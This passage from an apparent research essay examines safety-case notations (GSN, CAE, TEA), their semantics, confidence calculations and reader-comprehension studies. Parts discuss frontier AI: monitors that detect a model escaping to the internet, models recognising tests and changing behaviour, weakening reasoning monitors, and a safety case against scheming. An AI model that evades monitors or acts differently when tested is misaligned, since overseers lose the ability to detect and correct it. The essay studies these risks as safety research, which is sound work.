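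The 35-second figure therefore supports only one part of the claim. The claim also requires that monitors notice an escape and that somebody promptly orders a halt. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitors detect a connection to the internet. This removes the delay for a human decision but still depends on detection. A CAE diagram could give detection, decision and shutdown separate claims, so that readers could easily find the evidence for the weakest one.

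A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to write it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals and how the company handled them have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account.

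### What other companies and regulators ask for

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company plans, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case must identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels, but the commitment does not specify what form the argument should take.

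In 2024, Buhl and colleagues recommended that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. Later rules cover some of the same content. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to justify why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Unlike British law on offshore platforms, neither requires a regulator to approve a safety case before operation.

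In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with both sets of rules. The framework's processes apply to released models but only in some cases to models used internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's September guidelines on training therefore go further than the framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations.

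Frontier developers also largely choose their own targets. Car makers can follow an international standard that specifies how much risk reduction each safety function needs, whereas each frontier developer defines its own comparable levels for dangerous capabilities. A safety case can therefore show that a company met its threshold without showing that the threshold was strict enough, much as the triage developer's tests could not justify the 2-point limit.

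### Unsolved scientific problems

An aircraft designer can often predict the effect of a design decision from well-understood physics. A developer who removes dangerous material from a model's training data has no comparable theory for predicting what the model will be able to do, so the developer has to test it. Feakins and colleagues are right to ask for evidence from the whole of development, but much of it will still depend on tests of the model's behaviour.

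These tests are less reliable if the model can recognise them. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks training teams to check whether a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. If it does, even an accurate test report may reveal little about how the model will behave in use. This is an undercutting defeater that could apply to every behavioural test in the safety case.

Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which makes cheating easier to catch when the model writes out its intention to cheat. But Korbak and colleagues mention that this monitoring became less effective with OpenAI's Astra-class models, and that one of the researchers had been investigating why. A safety claim that relied on readable reasoning in one model may not hold for its successor.

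OpenAI's November statement concedes that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm. During research, the company therefore relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, however, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so containment offers less protection and the argument depends more on alignment. Releasing the model publicly increases that dependence, so the least well-supported claim becomes more important as more people use the model.

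Some researchers doubt that writing safety cases helps under these conditions. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that the exercise harms developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case guides how developers gather evidence from the start of development. That reply works only if developers are willing to leave claims visibly unsupported. In GSN, a developer who cannot yet show that a model is aligned could put a hollow diamond beneath that goal to show that it is unsupported. Reviewers would then have to decide whether the remaining safeguards are enough without evidence of alignment.

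## What does a formal semantics add to a diagram?

A formal semantics defines precisely what the elements and links in a diagram mean, so that a reader or a program can derive consequences from them. GSN has only a partial formal semantics. For example, a hollow diamond marks a goal as unsupported, but the standard has no rule for how that gap affects the goal above it or how much evidence would close it.

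### Degrees of formality

People call an assurance case "formal" for different reasons, and each kind of formality makes different mistakes easier to find.

| Degree | What it fixes | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Nothing beyond ordinary language | Whatever a careful reader notices |
| Boxes with a legend | What each shape or colour stands for | Whether a box holds the right kind of item |
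| Notation with rules of form | Which elements exist and how they may link | Forbidden links and loops |
| Claims written in logic | What follows from what | Missing premises and contradictions |
| Numerical confidence | How doubts about the parts combine | How far one weak item lowers confidence in the main claim |

A slide with coloured boxes and a key belongs in the second row. GSN and the TEA platform belong in the third, because both restrict which elements may link to each other. An example for the fourth is *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies the logical reasoning engine s(CASP) to cases written in Assurance 2.0, the framework behind the strict version of CAE.

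Authors do not have to go through these degrees in order. For example, a reviewer can attach a probability to a claim written in plain prose, and a strictly logical argument may contain no numbers.

### How formal is GSN?

GSN has a standardised form, but Benjamin Herd and colleagues describe its meaning as "largely informal" in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, published in May 2026. Experts must judge whether a goal needs all its sub-goals or only one, how a context affects a claim, how to treat conflicting evidence, and how much items of evidence overlap.

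Version 3 of the standard partly answers the first question by specifying, in English, that two sub-goals under a goal are together enough to establish it. It doesn't specify whether each is also necessary. In the triage case, the model might treat patients fairly even if staff never corrected it. Anyone calculating confidence in the main claim has to decide whether to allow for that possibility.

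Rushby made a similar complaint about both GSN and CAE in 2015, when GSN users were still debating what a context node meant. Rushby would prefer a text-based language with a defined meaning, which software could display as a GSN or CAE diagram. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues also point out in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) that GSN removes some of the ambiguity of prose, but that using it implies nothing about the quality of the argument. GSN can therefore fairly be called formal only in the sense that it has rules of form.

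### Deductive and inductive steps

Rushby requires sub-claims to strictly imply the claim above them, but only in reasoning steps, which support a claim with sub-claims. Evidential steps, which support a claim with evidence, are exempt. If an author has put both sub-claims and evidence directly under one claim, adding a sub-claim above the evidence separates the two kinds of step.

An evidential step is always inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim likely but doesn't guarantee it. Reviewers weigh the evidence together, and once it crosses some threshold they treat the claim as a "settled fact". A reasoning step should be deductive, so that the claim must be true if all its sub-claims are. One practical reason, according to Rushby, is that the reviewer of a deductive step has a definite question to answer, whereas there is no agreed test of whether an inductive step is good enough,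 which tempts authors to pad it with extra material "just in case".

Read this way, the top of the triage argument becomes:

```
Premise 1:   GapAtMost2(model) AND StaffCorrect(model)
             IMPLIES Fair(model)
Premise 2:   GapAtMost2(model)
Premise 3:   StaffCorrect(model)

Conclusion:  Fair(model)
```

Premise 1 is the side-claim from the CAE diagram, and GSN's rules don't require one. The author must also use each term in the same sense throughout. If "StaffCorrect" covers only day staff in the hospital's exercise but all staff in Premise 1, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises. The premises must also be consistent, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

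A theorem prover, a program that checks logical inferences, can confirm that this conclusion follows. Rushby shows the limits of this check with variations on a textbook example. A prover would reject "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is dead". It would accept "All men are mortal; Spiderman is a man; so Spiderman is mortal", because the mistake is in a premise rather than in the inference. It would also accept the triage argument, although Premise 1 does not account for the possibility that nurses catch errors more often in one group than in the other.

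Checking the logic is still useful. Rushby cites a study by Greenwell and colleagues, who found fallacies in all three published assurance cases they examined. Different reviewers found different errors, so human review alone may not be reliable.

It is less clear whether people can write large cases in which every step is deductive, and Rushby calls the proposal radical and untested. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a slightly weaker standard, treating an informal argument as an approximation to a deductive proof. Hawkins regards safety arguments as mostly inductive and expects better working practices to help more than new notations.

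### A semantics for confidence

Logic treats every claim as simply true or false. Herd and colleagues want to calculate how confident a reader should be in each claim, so they use Subjective Logic, a branch of probability theory that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Each goal, assumption and item of evidence receives an opinion made up of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Belief (*b*) is the weight in favour of the claim.
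- Disbelief (*d*) is the weight against it.
- Uncertainty (*u*) is the weight not committed either way, so *b* + *d* + *u* = 1.
- The base rate (*a*) is the probability before any evidence, often 0.5.

An assessor with *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations can calculate the first three:

```
b = r / (r + s + W)     d = s / (r + s + W)     u = W / (r + s + W)
```

*W* controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks and is usually 2. In the nurses' exercise, 36 successes and 4 failures give a belief of 0.857, a disbelief of 0.095 and an uncertainty of 0.048. If only 10 nurses had taken part and 9 had succeeded, the success rate would still be 90 per cent, but uncertainty would rise to 0.167. (These opinions concern whether a nurse catches the planted error. Getting from there to "Staff correct wrong ratings" takes another step.)

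Each link then has a rule for combining opinions:

| Relation in the argument | Rule |
|---|---|
| One item supports a claim | Conditional deduction, which also uses an opinion about the claim if the item holds and another if it fails |
| A claim needs all its sub-claims | Multiplication, the counterpart of "and" |
| Any one sub-claim is enough | Co-multiplication, the counterpart of "or" |
| Several sources bear on the same claim | Fusion, with separate versions for independent and dependent sources |
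| A claim depends on an assumption | Either keep the claim conditional, or use conditional deduction to include doubt about the assumption |

The semantics is compositional. The opinion about a claim depends only on the opinions about its parts and the rule that joins them, so an assessor can work upwards from the evidence. The two extra opinions in conditional deduction express Toulmin's warrant in numbers. A GSN author can give the reasons for them in a justification or at an assurance claim point.

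Herd and colleagues illustrate the method with a small safety argument. The top goal needs two sub-goals. The first has two sources of support, one of which has no evidence yet. The second holds if either of two protective measures works. On every link, the assessor has a belief of 0.95 in the claim if its support holds, with 0.05 left uncertain, and full disbelief in the claim if the support fails. With moderately good evidence, the results are:

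| Element | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the first sub-goal | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| First sub-goal | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Evidence for measure A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evidence for measure B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second sub-goal | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Top goal | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Belief in the second sub-goal is higher than belief in the evidence for either measure, because the goal can still be met if one measure fails. Even if all the cited evidence were perfect, belief in the top goal would reach only 0.86, because there is still some doubt about the links. With no evidence, the top goal has an uncertainty of 1 and a disbelief of 0, so a reader can tell an untested claim from a refuted one.

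The example shows how the rules work, but its inputs are illustrative. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that assessors still need a good way to choose opinions for the links, and that several of the rules assume independent evidence. AI developers often violate that assumption by calculating several measures from the same dataset. It is also easy to confuse doubt with ignorance. When the researchers vary their confidence in an assumption, they label one setting "full uncertainty" although its numbers represent total disbelief.

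### Combining two confidence values

Suppose reviewers of the triage case have a confidence of 0.9 in sub-claim 1, about error rates, and 0.8 in sub-claim 2, about staff corrections. Suppose also that the main claim is true exactly when both sub-claims are true. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence in the main claim is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the reviewers know nothing about how the two sub-claims depend on each other, they can only place the probability of the main claim between 0.7 and 0.8. Their doubts about the sub-claims are 0.1 and 0.2. If the sub-claims never fail together, the doubts add up to 0.3, which leaves 0.7. If sub-claim 1 fails only when sub-claim 2 does, the total doubt is 0.2, which leaves 0.8. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. If the sub-claims are sufficient but not necessary, the main claim could also be true for some other reason, so only the lower limit of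 0.7 still holds.

Multiplying probabilities soon produces very low figures in large arguments. With 100 independent claims at 0.99 each, confidence in the whole is only 0.37. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplication for general use. They choose a formula according to how the sub-claims relate to the main claim. Applied to 0.9 and 0.8, their formulas give very different answers:

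| How the sub-claims relate to the main claim | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both, and their dependence is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.70 |
| It needs both, and they are independent | Product | 0.72 |
| Each covers a separate half of the possible problems | Average | 0.85 |
| One covers everything that the other covers | Higher value | 0.90 |
| They remove doubts about the same claim independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.98 |

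A GSN diagram could look the same in all five cases. A semantics makes the author choose among them, which may matter more than the resulting number. The triage developer, for example, can't use the average, because a claim that needs both sub-claims can't be more probable than the less probable of the two. Bloomfield and Rushby use averages for arguments that address hazards one by one. That makes sense if the claim concerns whichever hazard occurs on one occasion, but not if the claim is that the system is safe from every hazard.

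It is sometimes correct to multiply the confidence in each step of a process. Bloomfield and Rushby revisit an example by Barrett and colleagues in which a developer claims that it would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack, update the safety case and then take the system offline. Confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps had succeeded, was 48, 81 and 56 per cent, so confidence in all three is about 22 per cent.

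### Objections to numerical confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) set out the main objections to such techniques. They found examples in which nine of the 12 they reviewed gave implausible results, and they could not construct fair tests for the other three.

With some methods, many strong sub-claims masked a serious weakness. With another, even a fatal weakness barely changed the result. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90 to 86 per cent. Results could also depend on how the author divided the argument. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95 per cent each raises the average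 to 90.9 per cent.

There was also little evidence that the methods work in practice. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same answers to set the method's parameters. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study showed that people could use the numbers to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

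Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic and dealt with all defeaters. A hopeless sub-claim or an incomplete hazard list would fail those checks. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, so 0.01 per cent confidence in the hazard list would reduce confidence in safety to almost nothing. On splitting, they argue that a tenth of a test campaign supports its claim less strongly than the whole campaign does, so the parts would not all keep 95 per cent confidence.

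This answers the extreme examples well. It helps less with a moderately weak sub-claim, because reviewers must still decide when a claim is good enough to count as true. Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, which a better formula does not provide.

A deeper problem is that evidence can make a claim more probable without supporting everything that follows from it deductively. Rushby gives an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but gives no reason to think the card is red. Rushby's remedy is to demand evidence for every part of a claim, here both "ace" and "hearts".

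Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also mention that managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about its seals. They recommend numbers mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* likewise recommends their earlier method only for a rough analysis and describes software that colours each node by its confidence.

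Effort is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, modelled the work that three methods require as an argument grows. One of them, Certus, required the most complex decisions in the worst case but less effort on average than the two older methods, which use Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory. A method that takes less effort might attract more users, but its results would not necessarily be more accurate.

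### The weak step in the triage case

The triage argument has a more basic problem than how to combine 0.9 and 0.8, because the test results don't justify a confidence of 0.9 in sub-claim 1. The observed gap of 1.5 percentage points comes from only 1,000 urgent cases in each group, and another 2,000 cases would probably produce a different gap by chance. Treating the cases as random samples, the usual calculation is:

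```
Standard error = sqrt(0.041 x 0.959 / 1000  +  0.056 x 0.944 / 1000)
               = 0.0096, or about 0.96 percentage points

95% interval   = 1.5 +/- 1.96 x 0.96
               = about -0.4 to 3.4 percentage points
```

The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of more than 3 points, so they don't establish whether the model stays within the 2-point limit. If a reviewer started with no view about the size of the gap, the results would justify a confidence of only about 0.7 in sub-claim 1. Confidence in the main claim would then be 0.56 if the sub-claims are independent, and between 0.5 and 0.7 if nobody knows how they depend on each other.

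The GSN, CAE and TEA versions are all well-formed, and none of them reveals this problem. The CAE version includes the side-claim that past cases resemble future patients, but even a perfectly representative sample can give a misleading result if it is too small. Different checks find different parts of the problem:

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of form | No error, because a test report may support a claim about error rates | Whether the report establishes the claim |
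| Logic | "The observed gap was 1.5 points" doesn't imply "the true gap is at most 2 points" | Whether the observed gap is a close enough estimate |
| Statistics | With 1,000 cases per group, the true gap could easily exceed 2 points | Whether a gap of 2 points is fair |
| Confidence calculation | How doubt about sub-claim 1 affects the main claim | Whether 0.9 was a reasonable starting value |

The logical check helps only if the author writes the observed result and the claim about the true gap as separate statements. If the author enters "the gap is at most 2 points" as a premise, a prover will treat it as true.

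A defeater can record the problem in the diagram. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) classes defeaters as a qualitative way to assess confidence, because they depend on expert judgement instead of a calculated score. This one is an undercutting defeater, so in GSN the challenge points to the link between the claim and the test report:

```
G2, goal: The rates at which the model wrongly rates urgent patients
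|         non-urgent differ by at most 2 percentage points between
|         the groups.
|
+-- SupportedBy --> Sn1, solution: Test report on past cases
        ^
        |
        +-- Challenges -- G4, goal: The test results are compatible
                          |         with a gap of up to 3.4 points.
                          |
                          +-- SupportedBy --> Sn3, solution:

Interval calculation
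```

A challenge aimed at G2 itself would need evidence that the gap exceeds 2 points, which nobody has.

Counting defeaters can't replace judging them. Rushby objects to a proposal to score a case by the proportion of defeaters it survives, because an author could raise the score by inventing many that are easy to answer. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) sets a stricter standard, requiring the developer to have dealt with every doubt and objection. Assurance 2.0 makes an exception for residual risks, but it wouldn't apply here because this doubt undermines one of only two sub-claims. The developer would have to resolve the doubt.

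One way to do so is to collect more data. If the error rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 14,000 urgent cases in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 2 points. However, a larger test might show that the true gap is above the limit. Alternatively, the developer could weaken sub-claim 1 to a gap of at most 3.4 points, which the existing results support much better. The developer would then have to justify a gap of 3.4 points as fair in the side-claim.

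## Which presentations do readers understand best?

No published experiment appears to compare a colour-coded assurance diagram, such as one from the TEA platform, with the same argument in GSN. TEA's developers gave up some expressive power to make cases easier to understand, but nobody seems to have measured whether they succeeded. The available evidence is practitioners' opinions and experiments on related kinds of diagram.

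"Understanding" also covers several outcomes, and a presentation may improve one while harming another. For example, a traffic-light diagram could help a board member find missing evidence quickly but make them trust everything marked green too much.

| Outcome | Possible task for a reader of the triage case |
|---|---|
| Finding information | Name the evidence for the claim that staff correct wrong ratings |
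| Reconstructing the argument | Explain which claims would lose support if the hospital withdrew the report on the nurses' exercise |
| Spotting a flaw | Decide whether the evidence justifies approval, and say what is wrong if it does not |
| Feeling confident | Rate from 0 to 100 how likely that decision is to be right |

High confidence is only desirable if the reader's decision is correct.

### What practitioners say

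*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* states that the key benefit for companies that adopt GSN is that the people involved in a project understand the safety argument better. This is plausible, but the paper reports it as companies' experience, not as a test result. A company that adopts GSN may be setting out its argument explicitly for the first time, in which case a well-organised outline might have helped just as much.

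Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). They had invited 45 people, and the nine who agreed had between 6 and 25 years of experience in fields such as aviation, railways and medical devices. Seven said that the clear structure of an assurance case helps developers and assessors communicate, and four said that the graphical form is easy to understand.

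The interviewees then rated the importance of each benefit from 1 to 5. Communication and help with thinking about safety both averaged 3.86, support for new systems that have no regulations yet averaged 3.71, and being easy to engage with averaged 3.14. These scores measure how much people valued each benefit, so 3.14 doesn't mean that they found the diagrams only moderately easy to engage with. The averages fit seven respondents better than nine, which suggests that two people skipped these questions.

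The practitioners considered large cases the biggest challenge, especially in graphical form. One assessor found graphs easy to understand "from a high level", which suggests that graphs help most with getting an overview. Five interviewees recommended adding text and tables, and one safety analyst used GSN only in small amounts, surrounded by explanatory text. Everyone in the study was a specialist, so it doesn't show how well a nurse or patient representative would understand these presentations.

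### Holloway's text notations

Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, a working paper from around 2008, questions whether diagrams suit everyone. Holloway accepts that GSN probably helps people who prefer pictures, but expects people who prefer words to find it confusing or unappealing, and reports belonging to the second group. The paper presents one small safety argument in five text formats:

- Normal prose, as in a court opinion or a work of philosophy.
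- Structured prose, which uses full sentences but labels each claim, context and item of evidence.
- An outline, with short numbered statements and indentation.
- A two-column proof, which gives a reason beside every statement.
- A notation based on the programming language LISP, in which brackets show what each element applies to.

In the outline format, the triage case looks like this:

```
Claim 1:       The triage model treats patient groups fairly.
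Context 1:     Trained staff use the model in one emergency department.
Strategy 1:    Argument over the model's errors and their
               correction by staff

   Claim 1.1:       The rates at which the model wrongly rates urgent
                    patients non-urgent differ by at most 2 percentage
                    points between the groups.
   Assumption 1.1:  Past cases resemble the patients the department
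                    will receive.
   Evidence 1.1:    Test report on past cases

   Claim 1.2:       Staff correct wrong ratings.
   Evidence 1.2:    Report on the nurses' exercise
```

The outline contains the same statements as the GSN diagram, and its numbering replaces the arrows. Readers don't need a key to the shapes, and a screen reader could read the outline aloud in order. Like a TEA diagram, it would be less convenient if one claim supported several others.

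The proof format changes more, because every statement needs a reason:

| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The rates on past cases differed by 1.5 points | Test report |
| 2. The rates for new patients differ by at most 2 points | 1, and the assumption that past cases resemble new patients |
| 3. Staff correct wrong ratings | Report on the nurses' exercise |
| 4. The model treats patient groups fairly | 2 and 3 |

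Readers can use the second column to check whether statements 2 and 3 establish statement 4. Holloway replaces the usual word "prove" with "establish" because safety arguments are rarely deductive. The format could still mislead readers who associate two-column proofs with certainty.

The LISP version makes the scope of the context exact, since the context applies to everything inside its brackets:

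```
(context OneDepartmentTrainedStaff
   (claim FairModel
      (strategy ErrorsAndCorrections
         (context PastCasesResembleNewPatients
            (claim GapAtMost2
               (evidence TestReport)))
         (claim StaffCorrect
            (evidence NursesExercise)))))
```

Software could read this easily, but the short names hide most of what a human reader needs.

Holloway's main argument for text is that lawyers and philosophers, who depend on complex arguments, have tried diagrams and still mostly write prose. The clearest safety case in Holloway's earlier research on fallacies was also in prose. Holloway predicted that safety engineers would eventually use mainly text, with diagrams in a supporting role. GSN remains popular, which counts against the prediction but is not evidence that readers understand it better.

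Holloway did not test these proposals with readers, and a preference for words doesn't show that someone reasons better with them. Holloway thought a fair experiment would be very difficult and said that apparently nobody had done one. Its designers would have to decide, for instance, whether failing to convince people of a true claim is worse than convincing them of a false one.

### An experiment on drawing assurance cases

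The experiment closest to a direct comparison tested how well people draw assurance cases, not how well they read them. In *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, Selviandro (2021) designed a graphical notation for SACM and compared it with GSN. The 82 participants were computing students at two Indonesian universities who had never worked with assurance cases.

Students spent about ten minutes reading a guide to one notation and then had a tutorial. After handing back the guide, they drew a small safety argument from a table, and they later repeated the exercise with the other notation. Selviandro gave each element one point for the correct shape and one for the correct position, then scaled the total to 100. GSN drawings averaged 67.98 and SACM drawings 58.71. Twenty-two GSN drawings and six SACM drawings were perfect. The average times were almost the same, at just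 under 11 minutes.

The result is weaker than it first appears. Students who used GSN second scored about 16 points higher with it than with SACM, whereas those who used it first scored less than 2 points higher. Selviandro reports a p-value of 0.03, but this matches a one-sided test, and Selviandro had predicted that SACM would do better. A two-sided test on the same averages and variances gives about 0.07, which falls short of the usual threshold of 0.05. (Both calculations treat the two sets of drawings as independent, although mostly the same students made them.)

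Before teaching students the notation, Selviandro also asked them what two SACM icons meant. Only 40 of 81 correctly identified the icon for a reference to a document. For the package of arguments icon, 25 of 80 were right, while 37 thought it was a note. Designers therefore can't assume that readers, even computing students, will understand a simple icon without being taught it.

Opinions about the notations did not always match performance. Among the students who learned SACM first, 40 per cent chose it as the easier notation to learn, more than chose GSN, although the group scored much lower with it. Experienced users in a separate survey also found SACM's notation more intuitive than an existing one. The survey involved different people and a different task, so it doesn't contradict the students' scores, but it is a reason not to substitute expert opinion for a test.

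### Experiments on colour, maps and tables

An argument map is a diagram of boxes and arrows that shows the reasons for and objections to a claim. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) describes an experiment with 400 first-year psychology students that compared ordinary text with a monochrome map and a coloured map, which used green for reasons and red for objections. All versions covered an argument about whether computers can think, and each came in a short form with 30 statements and a long form with 50.

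The students studied one version for 10 minutes. Without looking back at it, they filled in missing reasons and objections from memory, then sorted 12 statements into those that supported the main claim and those that opposed it. These were the average scores:

| Version | Recall, short form (out of 28) | Recall, long form (out of 28) | Comprehension, short form (out of 12) | Comprehension, long form (out of 12) |
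|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6.36 | 2.76 | 7.28 | 6.45 |
| Monochrome map | 7.60 | 4.28 | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| Coloured map | 7.87 | 5.13 | 6.47 | 6.74 |

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) reported in *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* that both coloured and monochrome argument maps improved recall compared with text. The coloured map's small lead was not statistically significant, and comprehension did not differ significantly between versions.

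The comprehension result doesn't show that the formats are equally easy to understand, because the test may have been too hard to detect a difference. The groups scored 6.45 to 7.28 out of 12, and guessing every answer would score 6 on average. Recall also matters less to a reviewer, who normally has the assurance case in front of them.

The colours in this experiment separated reasons from objections, whereas TEA's colours separate types of element. A reader of a TEA diagram could know that every orange box is evidence and still not notice that one of them doesn't support its claim. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether colouring assurance diagrams helps readers.

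In another of Dwyer's experiments, students who built an argument map and students who built a hierarchical outline both remembered more than students who summarised a text. This suggests that some of the benefit may come from making the structure explicit, which an outline like Holloway's does without boxes and arrows.

Research on security diagrams gives mixed results. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams that relied on icons. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, found that people understood graphical and textual notes on a threat diagram equally well, but took 23 per cent less time per task with the graphical ones. A diagram could therefore save a reviewer time without improving their answers.

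In *Text vs graphs in argument analysis*, twenty people analysed political debates with a text editor and a graph editor, and each tool had advantages and disadvantages. According to the study, there is little evidence that graphs are better than ordinary documents for this purpose. No participants in these experiments had to decide whether the argument for a system's safety or fairness was good enough, which is the main task for a reader of an assurance case.

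### Do safety cases work at all?

A presentation that everyone understands is still of little use if safety cases don't improve decisions. Cheng and colleagues list several published criticisms: safety cases come with too little guidance on building effective arguments, encourage confirmation bias, depend on the regulator's culture, and represent uncertainty poorly. It is hard to tell from accident statistics whether safety cases help, because an industry that introduces them often changes its laws and inspections at the same time.

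*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) provides some evidence from practice. It describes six assurance cases that the software company BlackBerry QNX prepared for its operating system between 2010 and 2016. Each had a GSN version for external auditors, who were satisfied every time, and a second version, based on probabilities, for the company's own engineers.

For the 2018 certification, the company kept GSN but added eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list reasons the system might be unsafe and then try to eliminate them. This exposed more than twenty problems that earlier cases had missed. Thirteen needed formal requests to the certification body for time to fix them. For example, programmers had always said they published the results of an automatic code check with each change. When someone asked if they could think of an exception, some recalled that they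 had not always published new results after revising a change.

The earlier auditors had approved cases that clearly had not exposed every problem. But the company had no comparison group, and another careful look at a familiar product might have found some of the same faults. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the examples in the paper. Changing the question may have mattered more than any change to the diagram.

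The notation may still affect how authors think. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the structure of a safety argument. Hobbs later cited it as some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias. This finding is about people who write safety cases, and only a test with readers could show whether they share the bias.

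*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also found faults in a safety case for frontier AI, Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims). Two outside reviewers each examined a separate branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work and recorded their doubts as defeaters. The faults included an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing side-warrants and unresolved defeaters.

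This shows that trained reviewers can find serious weaknesses when they work through a case systematically, but not whether a different layout would have helped them or how many of those weaknesses a less experienced reader would have noticed.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would plant a flaw in an argument and give people that argument in different presentations. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used a similar design in software engineering. It planted nine defects in each design document and reviewed the same documents with four methods, so differences between the documents could not explain differences in the results.

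Researchers could start by comparing five presentations of the triage case: a GSN diagram and a TEA diagram, each in black and white and in colour, and Holloway's outline. If they compared only a coloured TEA diagram with ordinary GSN, they could not tell whether any difference came from the colours or from the simpler notation. Matched versions are practical to produce, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) already presents part of a safety case both as a GSN diagram and as structured prose.

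An experiment comparing notations should use the same statements in every version of the assurance case. If only one version had a side-claim about what counts as fair, its readers might do better because they had more information. A second experiment could let authors follow each notation's normal rules, which would show how the notations compare in actual use.

The planted flaw should not depend on specialist knowledge. The triage test sample is too small to establish the 2-point limit, but a patient representative could miss this for lack of statistical training, however clear the diagram. A simpler flaw would be a mismatch between versions of the model:

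| Part of the case | Sound version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the main claim | The hospital uses version 2 of the model | The hospital uses version 2 of the model |
| Evidence about error rates | Test report on version 2 | Test report on version 1 |

The two cases differ by a single digit, but a reader can notice the problem only by connecting the evidence with the context.

The experiment would need several kinds of flaw, because a presentation that makes a mismatch obvious might hide a missing step in the reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published safety arguments into seven broad categories, which could supply realistic examples. Experts should check each planted flaw first. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers compared an original experiment with an altered one, chose the sounder design, and then judged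 whether the alteration was a fair and consequential flaw. Participants in the main experiment should see only one version of a case, because a side-by-side comparison would point them to the difference.

Some readers must receive the sound version. Otherwise a presentation that made people suspicious of everything would appear to be the best at revealing flaws. Suppose the results looked like this (the figures are invented):

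| Presentation | Readers who reject the flawed case | Readers who reject the sound case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 55% | 15% | 40 points |

Readers of presentation A catch more flawed cases but also reject most sound ones. Presentation B is much better at helping readers tell the two apart. The researchers should also ask readers to identify the flaw, since a reader could reject a flawed case for an irrelevant reason.

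Participants should include safety engineers, clinicians and members of the public, because a format that works for one group may fail for another. Everyone should have the same amount of training and time. After deciding, participants should rate their confidence before learning the correct answer. If the coloured diagram made people more confident but not more accurate, it would be a poor choice for approving systems, even if it helped them find information faster.

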